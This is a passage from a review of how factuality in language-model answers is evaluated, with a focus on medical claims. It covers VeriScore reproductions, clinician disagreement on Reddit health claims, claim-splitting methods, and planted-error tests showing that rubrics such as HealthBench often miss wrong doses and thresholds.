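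Duplicate claims and fragments inflate VeriScore's results, as irrelevant claims do. It counted "community leader" and "an community leader" as two supported claims about the same woman, and accepted song titles on their own as claims in a singer's biography.

### Evaluator choices beside training

Amatya and colleagues also changed parts of the evaluator while keeping the answers the same. The next table compares the effect of these changes on the base model's score with the effect of training with FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL or FactGRPO. It omits FAITH because that method's answers are so short.

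| Change to the evaluator | Measure | Base model's score | Effect of training on the same measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article instead of web search | Biography precision | 35% → 14% | −7 to −1 points |
| Irrelevant claims removed | Biography precision | 35% → 28% | −7 to −1 points |
| Irrelevant claims removed | Instruction precision | 62% → 49% | −4 to +1 points |
| K = 29 instead of K = 5 | Biography F1@K | 0.44 → 0.33 | −0.02 to +0.03 |
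| Another grader (gpt-oss-120b) | TruthfulQA accuracy | 42% → 47% | −19 to +2 points |

Changing the evidence had the largest effect. The subject's Wikipedia article supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported, while web search supported nearly all the claims that the article did.

K is often the median number of claims in the answers under test, so it depends on which models the tester includes. With five versions of FAITH in the pool, the median for biographies was 5, and with a single model it was 29. The F1@K scores of the same answers differed by more than 0.1 between these two values of K.

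For the models that write at length, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on instructions. The second grader changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels, but accuracy changed much less because many of the changes cancelled out or only moved answers between "wrong" and "not attempted".

Amatya and colleagues conclude that evaluator choices affect the scores more than the methods do. This is true of the methods' gains, but FactGRPO and FAITH lowered TruthfulQA scores by much more than using the second grader changed them. Raising K lowered every model's score but barely changed their order, so the choice of K matters mainly when comparing scores from different papers.

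Changing the evidence source was more serious because it changed the ranking. FLAME and FactGRPO had slightly lower biography precision than the base model with web search as evidence, but higher precision with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's advantage was statistically significant. The finding that no method improves biography precision therefore depends on the evidence source, much as the ranking of hallucination detectors in *The Illusion of Progress* depended on the grader.

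Even an unchanged evaluator gives different results from run to run. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

### The human audit

Two authors checked 300 claims by hand, 50 from each of the six models. They did not see the automatic labels, used only the evidence they were given, and judged whether each claim was relevant to the prompt as well as whether the evidence supported it. Both marked 24 of the 300 as not being claims.

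The annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held for the base model's biographies, the share of supported claims would be about 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 57%, not 35%. This estimate is rough, because the sample mixes six models and two kinds of prompt, and the claims on which the annotators disagreed are probably the harder ones. Still, an evaluator error of this size would be as large as the gain that Chen and colleagues reported.

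The relevance filter made a similar mistake. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. Nearly half of the removed claims were relevant, so the drops of 4 to 15 points overstate how much irrelevant material the answers contain.

### How far the conclusion reaches

The common test can rule out large gains from the models that Amatya and colleagues trained. It detected FactGRPO's change of 0.017 in F1@20, so a gain of 20 points in precision would have been obvious, but it could easily have missed smaller gains. FactAlign's 1.9 extra points on TruthfulQA amount to about 16 more right answers out of 817, which may be chance or a small real improvement. Each method was trained only once, so how much the results would vary between training runs is unknown.

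These models may not represent the published methods. All have 8 billion parameters and received light fine-tuning, and some had much shorter training than the originals. The version of FLAME also broke the method's central rule, because its fine-tuning data included text by Llama 2 70B instead of the model's own answers. Lin and colleagues had found that this kind of unfamiliar material makes a model less factual. The reproduction at 70 billion parameters is a fairer test of FLAME, and there the method improved biographies by 2.6 points.

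Two authors, including the first, work partly at Factiverse, a fact-checking company that could benefit if people believed training cannot make models reliable. But they also criticize automated fact-checking, and they released their code, data and trained models so that others can check the work.

The reproduction team wrote to all five original teams about differences between their papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team had replied by the time the reproduction was published. It supplied the missing training data for the Wikipedia corrections and confirmed that it had lost the settings for Llama 3.

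FactGRPO has the largest published gain in precision but remains the least tested of the five methods. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore both to train their model and to evaluate it, though VeriScore ran on different language models for the two tasks, and they acknowledge that no human checked the results. People would need to check a fully trained model's answers for both accuracy and relevance to establish whether the gain is real.

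## Medical claims judged by clinicians and by automatic pipelines

Ibuprofen is a reasonable treatment for a sprained ankle, but not if the patient has a stomach ulcer. A grader without the patient's medical history cannot tell whether the advice is right. Medical evidence also varies in strength. A randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance, counts for more than a study that only observes patients, and both count for more than a report on a single patient. Many everyday beliefs about health have never been tested in a trial. New evidence can reverse old advice. American doctors used to recommend daily aspirin to many older people to prevent a first heart attack, but since 2022 a national expert panel has advised against starting it at 60 or over, and web pages from both periods are still online.

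### Five clinicians and twenty claims from Reddit

In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) had clinical experts do the job of an automatic fact-checker. They hired five experts through a freelancing site, and each judged the same 20 health claims from Reddit, in rounds of ten, five and five. The rounds included a total of four hours of meetings in which the experts discussed their disagreements and the researchers revised the instructions.

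In the final round, a language model first summarised each claim as a group of patients, a treatment and an outcome. Software then searched about 800,000 trial abstracts for the ten closest matches. The experts rated how well each abstract's patients, treatment and outcome matched the claim, whether the abstract was relevant overall, and if so, whether it supported the claim. They then gave a verdict on the claim from the abstracts alone, and could add a second from their own clinical knowledge. The possible verdicts ranged from "supports" to "refutes" and included "no relevant abstracts". The experts explained each verdict in writing, and each claim took about 20 minutes.

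| What the experts judged in the final round | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether the treatment matched | 0.71 |
| Whether the patients matched | 0.42 |
| Whether the outcome matched | 0.20 |
| Whether the abstract was relevant overall | 0.16 |
| Whether the abstract supported the claim | 0.17 |
| Verdict on the claim from the abstracts | 0.12 |
| Verdict on the claim from the expert's own knowledge | −0.18 |

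Five experts each judged five claims from the abstracts, and 20 of their 25 verdicts were "no relevant abstracts". All five experts chose that label for three of the claims. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the usual task, in which a system receives a claim and returns a verdict, lacks construct validity, meaning that the label does not measure what it is supposed to.

### Grapefruit and seizure drugs

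The paper's example of an unverifiable claim comes from an epilepsy forum. Someone asks whether grapefruit interacts with two seizure drugs, oxcarbazepine and levetiracetam, and believes it may change how they work. The patients in this claim are people with epilepsy, the treatment is eating grapefruit, and the outcome is how well the drugs work. No trial has tested this, and one may be infeasible because researchers would have to feed grapefruit to people who depend on these drugs and see whether they had more seizures.

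Some medical questions can be answered without a trial. For example, grapefruit blocks a gut enzyme that breaks down many drugs, and pharmacologists can find out whether the enzyme breaks down a particular drug in the laboratory or from the blood of a few volunteers. A checker that accepts only trials would miss this evidence.

The experts' work pointed to four reasons why a claim may have no trial:

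- The claim names no treatment. A first-round post that people with epilepsy are much more likely to die of COVID seems to be of this kind.
- Testing the treatment would be unethical, as it would be to make people smoke.
- The combination of patients, treatment and outcome is too specific for anyone to study. The experts said this of a claim about Trikafta, a drug for cystic fibrosis.
- A trial would be possible, but its result would be of little use to medicine.

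Before the final round, the researchers had a language model remove claims that no trial could ethically test, and most of the remaining verdicts still found no relevant evidence. (The filter would probably have removed the grapefruit claim, since its instructions rule out harmful interactions between food and drugs. That claim is not among the 20 that the paper lists.)

However, a relevant trial may exist even when the verdict was "no relevant abstracts", because the experts judged only what the software found, and the software was not very good. When the researchers tried eight versions of the search on five claims, an expert rated the abstracts from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (relevant), and no version averaged more than 1.7. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the search may have missed the best evidence. They also call the experts' performance an idealised upper bound for automatic systems.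 That is hard to accept, because a system that searched better, or read whole papers, could have settled claims that these experts could not.

### How much the low kappa shows

Five claims are too few to estimate how often clinicians disagree, and these five came from only two forums, one on ADHD and one on cystic fibrosis. The paper warns against overgeneralising from the figures.

Kappa is also low partly because one label dominated. Under Fleiss' kappa, the usual version for more than two judges, only one pattern of verdicts fits the published figures. In that pattern, two experts judging the same claim gave the same verdict 70% of the time. But with four fifths of all verdicts being "no relevant abstracts", chance alone would produce about 66%:

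kappa = (0.700 − 0.658) / (1 − 0.658) ≈ 0.12

If the experts had used all six labels equally often, the same 70% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.64. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to uneven label use, is about 0.68 for the actual verdicts.

The higher figures are also incomplete, since most of the agreement was about the absence of evidence. On the two claims where at least one expert found something relevant, only 5 of 20 pairs of experts agreed in the same reconstruction. This looks like serious disagreement, though it covers only two claims. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the same experts agreed well on whether the treatments matched.

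### One set of trials, several readings

In the second round, experts read the same evidence differently when judging a claim from someone with lupus whose doctor wanted to prescribe prednisone, a steroid, to reduce kidney inflammation. Their explanations ranged from support, through partial support and partial refutation, to the view that none of the ten abstracts was relevant.

Nearly all of these trials gave every patient a steroid and compared the drugs added to it. One expert inferred that the patient might well receive at least a low dose of prednisone. Another pointed out that without a group that took no prednisone, the trials could not show whether it works. Both readings are sensible, but they lead to different labels. The post also mentioned a second drug, and some experts judged the combination, so the researchers specified which treatment to judge in the final round.

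Vague wording also caused disagreement. Someone with ADHD wrote that certain herbs are proven to help with "regulating the cycle". Some experts took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms, and others skipping menstruation altogether. The writer was mainly worried that their ADHD medication stopped working for about ten days of each cycle. The experts considered this premise mistaken but disagreed on whether it should affect the verdict. Labeling the claim about herbs "true" would not have corrected the premise or solved the writer's problem.

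Experts who agree on the facts can also choose different labels. Another post asked whether pineapple juice helps with sinus problems. If it helps a little but takes longer than the writer hopes, one expert might call the claim slightly inaccurate, while another might call it false because believing it could keep someone from a better treatment. The medical students who checked answers for *Med-HEAL* also differed in strictness.

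### Conversation in place of verdicts

Joseph and colleagues propose that a medical fact-checker should talk with people the way a doctor does. It would ask what the person means and wants to know, correct mistaken assumptions, and redirect an untestable question to a related one that studies can answer. If it couldn't find one, it would give no verdict. It could use weaker evidence than trials if it explained the limitations, and it would present the range of expert opinion instead of a single label.

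The best support for this comes from the meetings, where experts who had chosen different labels often accepted each other's explanations as valid. The researchers did not build or test such a system, and they expect it to be slower and harder to scale. They suggest evaluating one with simulated patients who need specific information.

Verdicts are still useful, because anyone who compares two chatbots on thousands of answers needs labels that a program can count. If a system tells a person with ADHD during a conversation that herbs won't help, someone still has to check whether that is true. Many medical claims, such as the claim that antibiotics do not cure colds, are clear enough to label. "No relevant evidence" is also a useful verdict, and the experts reached it unanimously on three claims out of five. The study makes a good case for giving checkers that option and for settling what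 a claim means before judging it, but its case for giving up labels altogether is weaker.

### How general-purpose splitting breaks medical answers

Software usually has to extract the claims from a chatbot's answer before they can be checked. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) examined how well FActScore and VeriScore, two of the claim-by-claim evaluators described earlier, extract claims from medical answers. They took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply, and had Llama 3.1 405B rewrite each doctor's reply as a friendlier message without adding medical content. Such messages contain sympathy, instructions, reports of what the doctor said, and advice that applies only under certain conditions.

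According to one message, if the tests a patient wanted were rare, the doctor might suggest a specialist who knew them better. The table compares FActScore's claims with a corrected version.

| Version | Claim | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | "The tests are rare." | Invented, because the message only said "if" |
| FActScore | "The tests are uncommon." | Invented for the same reason |
| FActScore | "They may recommend that you see a specialist." | Drops the condition and doesn't explain who "they" are |
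| Corrected | "If the tests are rare or uncommon, seeing a specialist is helpful." | Keeps the condition |
| Corrected | "The specialist is more familiar with rare or uncommon types of tests." | Explains which specialist is meant |

The corrected claims come from one of eight examples that the researchers edited by hand and included in MedScore's instructions, not from a system's output. They change the meaning slightly, since a doctor who "may recommend" a specialist has not said that seeing one is helpful.

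MedScore is a new set of instructions for splitting sentences into claims, which the researchers ran on GPT-4o mini. The model receives the whole answer along with the sentence it has to split. It must keep every condition, replace vague references with what they refer to, and turn advice and commands into statements. It leaves out sympathy and personal history, and can label a sentence as containing nothing to check.

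Two of the researchers then marked which claims were valid in three of the 300 answers:

| Method | Average claims per answer | Claims in the three answers | Valid claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 75 | 14 (19%) |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 39 | 28 (72%) |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 10 | 9 (90%) |

VeriScore's claims were the cleanest, but it extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers. MedScore found about three times as many valid claims as VeriScore and twice as many as FActScore. People with a stake in the result marked three answers, which is a very small sample.

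Turning advice into statements can also hide its danger. For a second test, Huang and colleagues used answers that members of the public had written on Yahoo's question site. One answer recommended treating a fever by bathing in lukewarm water mixed with rubbing alcohol, which is dangerous because the body can absorb the alcohol through the skin and lungs. MedScore extracted two claims from the answer: that lukewarm baths are a suggested method for managing a fever, and that rubbing alcohol can be added to lukewarm water. The second claim is true, but it leaves out the bathing. The paper lists both claims as valid, and a grader could reasonably accept both.

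### The same answers, from 32% to 95%

Huang and colleagues scored the 300 rewritten replies using each splitting method and four ways of checking the claims. The figures are the average shares of claims accepted.

| How the claims were checked | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32% | 70% | 82% |
| OpenBioLLM's own knowledge | 84% | 95% | 94% |
| The doctor's original reply | 81% | 93% | 94% |
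| Passages from a medical library | 45% | 63% | 65% |

With GPT-4o as the checker, the method of splitting answers into claims changes the score by 50 points. The checker had to answer "False" if it could not verify a claim, so a sentence such as "Your doctor wanted to clarify a few things" counts as an error. FActScore extracts many such sentences. OpenBioLLM, a medical model, received the same instructions but accepted most of the invalid claims, so the high scores it gave don't show that the answers are accurate.

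Comparing claims with the doctor's reply tests faithfulness. Checking them against the library comes closer to testing factuality, but the result depends on the search. Both rows use MedScore's claims and the same grader, Mistral Small 3, yet the score fell from 93% with the doctor's reply to 63% with the library. Unless the doctors were wrong about a third of the time, much of this drop is due to evidence that was missing from the library or that the search failed to find. Huang and colleagues found that the grader rejected true claims mainly because it lacked relevant passages. Very general claims passed too easily because they matched many passages. The researchers had already removed Wikipedia from the library because searches sometimes returned plots of medical films and television dramas.

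VeriScore's averages also exclude the 44 answers from which it extracted no claims, so they cover a slightly different set of answers. Huang and colleagues recommend reporting several scores instead of relying on one, using different sources, graders and ways of splitting answers into claims.

### MedFact and labels that a model drafted

Researchers need medical claims with reliable labels to find out which grader to trust. In *MEDFACT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled 7,409 claims from a language model's answers to 1,321 Chinese medical questions. For each claim, they retrieved the top three Google results, which GLM-4-Long condensed into a short passage. The same model then proposed a label, and two undergraduates with medical backgrounds reviewed and corrected it.

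The final labels are 66.4% supported, 20.7% partially supported, 10.1% uncertain and 1.8% not applicable (the evidence was irrelevant). Only 1.0%, or about 72 claims, are refuted.

Drafting the labels with a model makes a dataset of this size affordable, but people tend to accept a plausible label they are shown. The reported kappa of 0.82 does little to rule this out, because it comes from a third annotator who reviewed samples of the students' work. Having people label a sample without seeing the draft, as OpenAI did for SimpleQA, would have been more informative. In a separate comparison, people matched the final labels on 89% of 2,000 claims, which is reassuring if they had not seen the drafts, but the paper does not say whether they had.

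In a worked example about liver disease, the students changed two of ten labels. One change is puzzling. They moved the claim that liver disease may darken the urine from "partially supported" to "uncertain", although the condensed evidence said that dark urine may indicate liver dysfunction, particularly together with pale stools and jaundice. The claim that liver disease may cause pale stools had the same passage as evidence and kept its label of "supported".

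The labels also record only whether the retrieved text supports a claim. For example, the claim that there are usually no strict restrictions on sexual activity after an abortion is labeled as refuted because the retrieved text recommended waiting at least a month. Britain's National Health Service tells patients they can have sex as soon as they feel ready, so a search that returned its page would have led to a different label.

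Accuracy on this dataset is easy to misread because so many claims are supported. A grader that marked every claim in the test portion as supported would be right 64% of the time, and five of the nine model setups that Chen and colleagues tested without further training did worse. The best, GPT-4o mini, reached 71%. The test portion contains only about 15 refuted claims, so it provides very little evidence of whether a grader would catch a dangerous error.

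### Where graders agree with people

Studies from 2026 report much better agreement between automatic graders and people than the clinicians had with one another (a kappa of 0.12). *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab et al., 2026) studied how watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify AI-written text, affect answers to medical exam questions. Gemini 3 Flash checked the answers for errors, and a board-certified physician independently annotated 500 answers and 150 pairs of answers. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan et al., 2026) tested models on 7,031 questions about medical images and compared its grader, Qwen3.5-27B, with two medically trained evaluators on a tenth of them.

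| Study | What the grader judged | Kappa, grader and human | Kappa, two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieff and colleagues | Invented medical terms | 0.75 | – |
| Rieff and colleagues | Real terms used wrongly | 0.42 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Whether the final answer was right | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Yang and colleagues | Errors in describing the image | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Yang and colleagues | Errors in medical knowledge | 0.79 | 0.82 |
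| Yang and colleagues | Errors in reasoning | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Invented terms are easier to recognise than real terms used wrongly. One watermarked model wrote "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels, and another answer named an antibiotic that does not exist. To notice that a real term is wrong, a grader has to know, for example, that benzodiazepines make certain channels in nerve cells open more often, not for longer. The physician and Gemini agreed much less on errors of this kind, and a second grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also agreed with Gemini only moderately (0.50). Rieff and colleagues call the agreement on their main measures "substantial", which is too strong a word for a kappa of 0.42. Some of their other kappas are low because the errors are rare, which also lowered the clinicians' kappa on Reddit claims.

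In Yang and colleagues' test, the grader compares each answer with a reference answer and each step of the reasoning with a reference explanation, so it doesn't need to search for evidence or guess what a patient meant. But another Qwen model wrote the explanations, and Qwen3.5-27B itself screened them, checking that they were complete and led to the right answer. The high kappas show that the grader applies this reference much as people do, but the reference could still contain medical errors.

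Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, also report that their grader agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, using both kappa and Gwet's AC1. Both raters were authors of the paper, which does not describe them as clinicians. The grader could consult a human-written explanation of the right answer or the patient's own records. Rubric tests such as HealthBench also specify in advance what a good answer should contain. The experts who judged Reddit claims had no such help, so good agreement on these tasks does not mean that a grader could replace them.

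Many medical claims remain unsettled even when checked against references. For exam questions, Jang and colleagues compared each claim with the supplied explanation, then searched about 347,000 passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. In the explanations GPT-5.4 mini wrote on its own, these sources contradicted 4.2% of the claims and could neither support nor refute another 11.0%. The paper counts both groups as hallucinations, though it calls its figure for the unsettled ones an upper bound. The study also compared a single DeepSeek-V4.1-flash model with a panel in which three copies answered as specialists and a fourth combined their answers. The share of contradicted claims was 5.6% for the single model and 4.9% for the panel, but the share of unsettled claims rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. The panel therefore had a lower hallucination rate than the single model if only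 contradicted claims count, but a higher one if unsettled claims count too.

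## Medical answers with deliberately planted errors

When a grader and a clinician disagree about a medical answer, it is often unclear which is wrong. Planted-error experiments avoid this problem. Researchers take an answer, change one thing to create a known error, and score both versions with the same evaluator. An evaluator that detects the error gives the altered version a lower score.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used more than 6,000 pairs of medical answers, each with an original and a version containing a planted error. In one pair, the original answer suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child's ear infection. The altered version suggested aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome in children. Suppose a hypothetical rubric gives 8 points for telling the parents when to see a doctor, 5 for recommending pain relief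 and 3 for plain language. Both versions would earn all 16 points. If the rubric also deducted 8 points for recommending aspirin, the altered version would score only 50%.

Because the two versions are otherwise the same, differences in style or general quality cannot explain a difference in score. However, the experiment doesn't show how often models make such errors on their own. Models' own errors may also be easier to notice than planted ones, because a model that misunderstands a question may go wrong throughout its answer.

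### The benchmarks

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria in total. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 general ones appear in many rubrics. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, so their HealthBench scores are not strictly comparable with OpenAI's.

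HealthBench Professional (2026) has 525 tasks from clinicians' work, such as choosing a treatment, writing notes and finding evidence. Its rubrics average about two criteria, compared with 11 for HealthBench, and GPT-5.4 grades the responses.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online communities where verified physicians answer questions. A small language model turns each physician's reply into about six criteria. Two physicians reviewed 292 of these criteria, and one accepted 96% and the other 91%.

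MedHallu (2025) pairs correct answers to medical research questions with false ones written by a language model. It rates each pair as easy, medium or hard, depending on how many of three other models failed to spot the false answer.

### How far physicians agree on HealthBench

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether answers met the 34 general criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Nearly every case had two judges, and 77% of judgements were "met". Two physicians who each chose "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 35% of cases, so the implied kappa is about 1 − 0.225 / 0.354 ≈ 0.36.

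Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this disagreement, since a physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, and in 13% where it had neither problem. They also disagreed in 13% of cases where the medical question had no settled answer. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although ambiguity and missing information explained only about 3% of its variation.

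GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. Its macro-F1 against their judgements is 0.71, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians, depending on the theme. However, because it grades against set criteria, it will still miss an error that no criterion covers.

### How Farrow and colleagues planted the errors

Farrow and colleagues drew up 13 error types from published research on medical models and revised them with clinicians. Four are factual errors: wrong doses, wrong thresholds (such as a blood pressure target), wrong treatments and fabricated evidence. Three concern the patient's case: missed contraindications, wrong diagnoses and unsupported additional diagnoses. Two are triage errors: telling a patient to wait when they need care (under-triage) and sending them to hospital unnecessarily (over-triage). The other four are omissions, failure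 to ask for necessary information, overconfidence and overgeneralisation.

OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two models then decided which error types could fit each answer, and an error type was used only if both agreed that it fit. For the main results, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite edited the answers to insert the errors. A program checked the size of each edit. A dosage error, for example, could delete at most six tokens and add at most six. Another model checked that the edit contained exactly one error of the right type, could affect the patient's care and read naturally. If an edit failed, the editing model tried once more.

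Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs. Two reviewers saw each pair with the change highlighted and said whether that change could alter the patient's diagnosis or management. They said yes in 80% of the 234 reviews. The published figures imply that both reviewers said yes for 76 pairs, both said no for five, and they disagreed on 36.

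"Could" is an easy standard to meet, but the reviewers were unanimous about wrong doses, wrong thresholds and under-triage. They disagreed most about fabricated evidence. One altered answer cited an invented registry study to support a true statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist said the invented study would not change the patient's management, while a doctor said the patient might consent to surgery because of it.

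### Most planted errors left the score unchanged

Farrow and colleagues scored each pair with the benchmark's own rubric and grader. They summarise the results with a paired AUROC, the share of pairs in which the original scores higher plus half the share of ties. A rubric that never registers an error gets 0.5.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scores higher | Tie | Altered version scores higher | Paired AUROC |
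|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks, and HealthBench Professional barely did better than chance.

In 11% of the HealthBench pairs, the answer with the error scored higher. Random variation in grading probably explains many of these cases, since regrading the same answers on another day changed the result for 13% of the pairs. If this variation raises scores as often as it lowers them, it also accounts for about 11 percentage points of the 31% of pairs in which the original scored higher. By this estimate, the rubrics detected only about 20% of the planted errors on HealthBench, 9% on LiveMedBench and 3% on HealthBench Professional.

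The mix of errors makes little difference to the HealthBench result. Fabricated evidence fits almost any answer and accounts for 23% of the pairs, but giving 12 of the error types equal weight raises the AUROC only to 0.62. (The thirteenth, failure to ask for information, has only six pairs.)

Using a better grader improves detection somewhat. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but ties were still the most common result with each. Errors were also easier to detect in the answers of OpenBioLLM, a weaker medical model (0.664), than in o3's (0.608), partly because o3's answers are longer. HealthBench may therefore be least sensitive to errors in the long answers of strong models.

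### Which errors the rubrics caught

The next table shows the HealthBench results for 12 of the error types. "No relevant criterion" is the share of altered answers whose rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content.

| Planted error | Reviews saying it could change care | No relevant criterion | Original scores higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 24% | 73% | 0.846 |
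| Wrong treatment | 94% | 45% | 61% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 47% | 57% | 0.761 |
| Over-triage | 72% | 47% | 47% | 0.675 |
| Omission | 94% | 35% | 34% | 0.615 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 31% | 0.593 |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 64% | 20% | 0.552 |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 79% | 18% | 0.541 |
| Additional diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 19% | 0.524 |
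| Wrong threshold | 100% | 88% | 16% | 0.518 |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 95% | 19% | 0.516 |

Wrong doses and thresholds are the most worrying errors, because every reviewer thought they could change the patient's care and the rubrics hardly detected them. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain knows that a good answer must mention emergency care, but cannot foresee every drug, dose and target that a model might mention.

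Farrow and colleagues conclude that coverage is the main limit on what rubrics can catch, but their results for individual criteria suggest another limit. Criteria about the altered content had an AUROC of 0.609, so each marked down the altered answer only about 22 percentage points more often than the original. One likely reason is that many of these criteria don't depend on the detail that changed. For a dosage error, a criterion counted as relevant if it referred to the drug, so an answer that recommends ten times the right dose of paracetamol still meets a criterion that only requires recommending paracetamol.

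HealthBench questions with longer rubrics had fewer ties but no better AUROC, because extra criteria unrelated to the planted error change the score at random.

### Why criteria need to name a fact

On MedHallu, Farrow and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the rubric. One rubric applied the same 12 general criteria to every question, such as requiring the answer to be medically accurate. Two systems, OpenRubrics and RubricHub, used language models to write a separate rubric for each question. OpenRubrics is meant to produce general principles, while RubricHub lists specific facts. The table gives the paired AUROC for two of the three graders.

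| Rubric | Criteria per question | Qwen3-14B, all pairs | GPT-4.1, all pairs | Qwen3-14B, hard pairs | GPT-4.1, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every question | 12 | 0.583 | 0.794 | 0.397 | 0.641 |
| OpenRubrics | 8 | 0.626 | 0.669 | 0.513 | 0.580 |
| RubricHub | 29 | 0.785 | 0.826 | 0.736 | 0.792 |

A grader deciding whether an answer is "medically accurate" needs medical knowledge. GPT-4.1 often had enough, but Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, scored the false answer higher in 47% of the hard pairs and the correct one higher in only 26%. RubricHub uses criteria such as "states that type 1 diabetes results from an autoimmune attack on insulin-producing cells". The grader then only has to check whether the answer contains that fact, so the difference between the two graders almost disappears.

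About 79% of RubricHub's criteria name a checkable fact. When Farrow and colleagues removed these criteria, GPT-4.1's AUROC on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 4% to 39%. Some of the extra ties would have appeared anyway, since a rubric with a fifth of its criteria has fewer chances to separate two answers. A comparison of single criteria is less open to this objection. Among criteria that at least one answer met, 69% of the factual ones separated the correct answer from the false one, compared with 32% of the others. (These percentages may be off, because the published breakdown contains no criteria that only the false answer met, yet the false answer scored higher in 19% of the pairs.)

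MedHallu is also an unusually easy test for RubricHub because the correct answer is the conclusion of a research abstract, and RubricHub had access to the rest of the abstract when it generated the criteria. A small model that only checked whether the abstract supported each answer did nearly as well.

For HealthBench, Farrow and colleagues tried adding one criterion for each type of error. GPT-4.1 then flagged 91% of the fabricated evidence and 86% of the over-triage, but only 31% of the wrong doses and 17% of the wrong thresholds. It also called most of the real studies it was shown fabricated, so the 91% doesn't mean that it can recognise fabricated evidence. When the researchers replaced invented studies with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 called 29 of 30 fabricated, in some cases because it thought their date was in the future. It was also wrong about eight of ten older real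 studies.

### Checking the tied answers with web search

Farrow and colleagues also ran a simplified version of SAFE, Google DeepMind's search-based checker, on 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied on rubric scores. They excluded omissions and failures to ask for information, because removing text leaves no false claim to look up. GPT-4.1 checked about 32 claims per answer.

The checker extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors. It did well on some errors that rubrics usually miss, flagging every fabricated study and 94% of the wrong doses that it had extracted as claims. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers.

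How bad this is depends on what the 55.3% counts, and the paper describes it in two ways. The main text refers to claims from the original answers, which suggests that the checker flagged at least one of the 32 claims in 55.3% of the original answers. If flags are independent, a rate of 2.5% per claim would produce this figure. The appendix describes the figure as the result for the original claim that the planted error later replaced. In that case, the checker flagged more than half of the unaltered claims it was tested on, and many of the planted errors it caught were in places it would have flagged anyway.

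Nobody had checked whether o3's original answers were right, so some of the flags may be correct. In OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations, 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong. If HealthBench answers are similar, most of them contain at least one wrong claim, and flags on 55.3% of the answers could all be correct. But if the checker flagged 55.3% of individual claims, most of the flags must be false alarms. For example, if one claim in ten is wrong and the checker flags 87.5% of wrong claims and 55.3% of right ones, only about 15% of its flags are correct. Clinicians could settle much of this by reviewing a few dozen of the flagged original answers.

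Specialised medical sources might reduce false alarms, but Farrow and colleagues could not afford to test MedScore because it split each answer into about 170 claims.

### What rubrics measure besides facts

Rubrics also cover things that a claim checker cannot assess. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists factual accuracy, safe escalation, completeness and following instructions among the things HealthBench's criteria address. An answer about chest pain can contain only true statements and still fail to tell the patient to call an ambulance, and a rubric can deduct points for that omission. In the planted-error tests, HealthBench's rubrics caught this kind of failure more often than any other.

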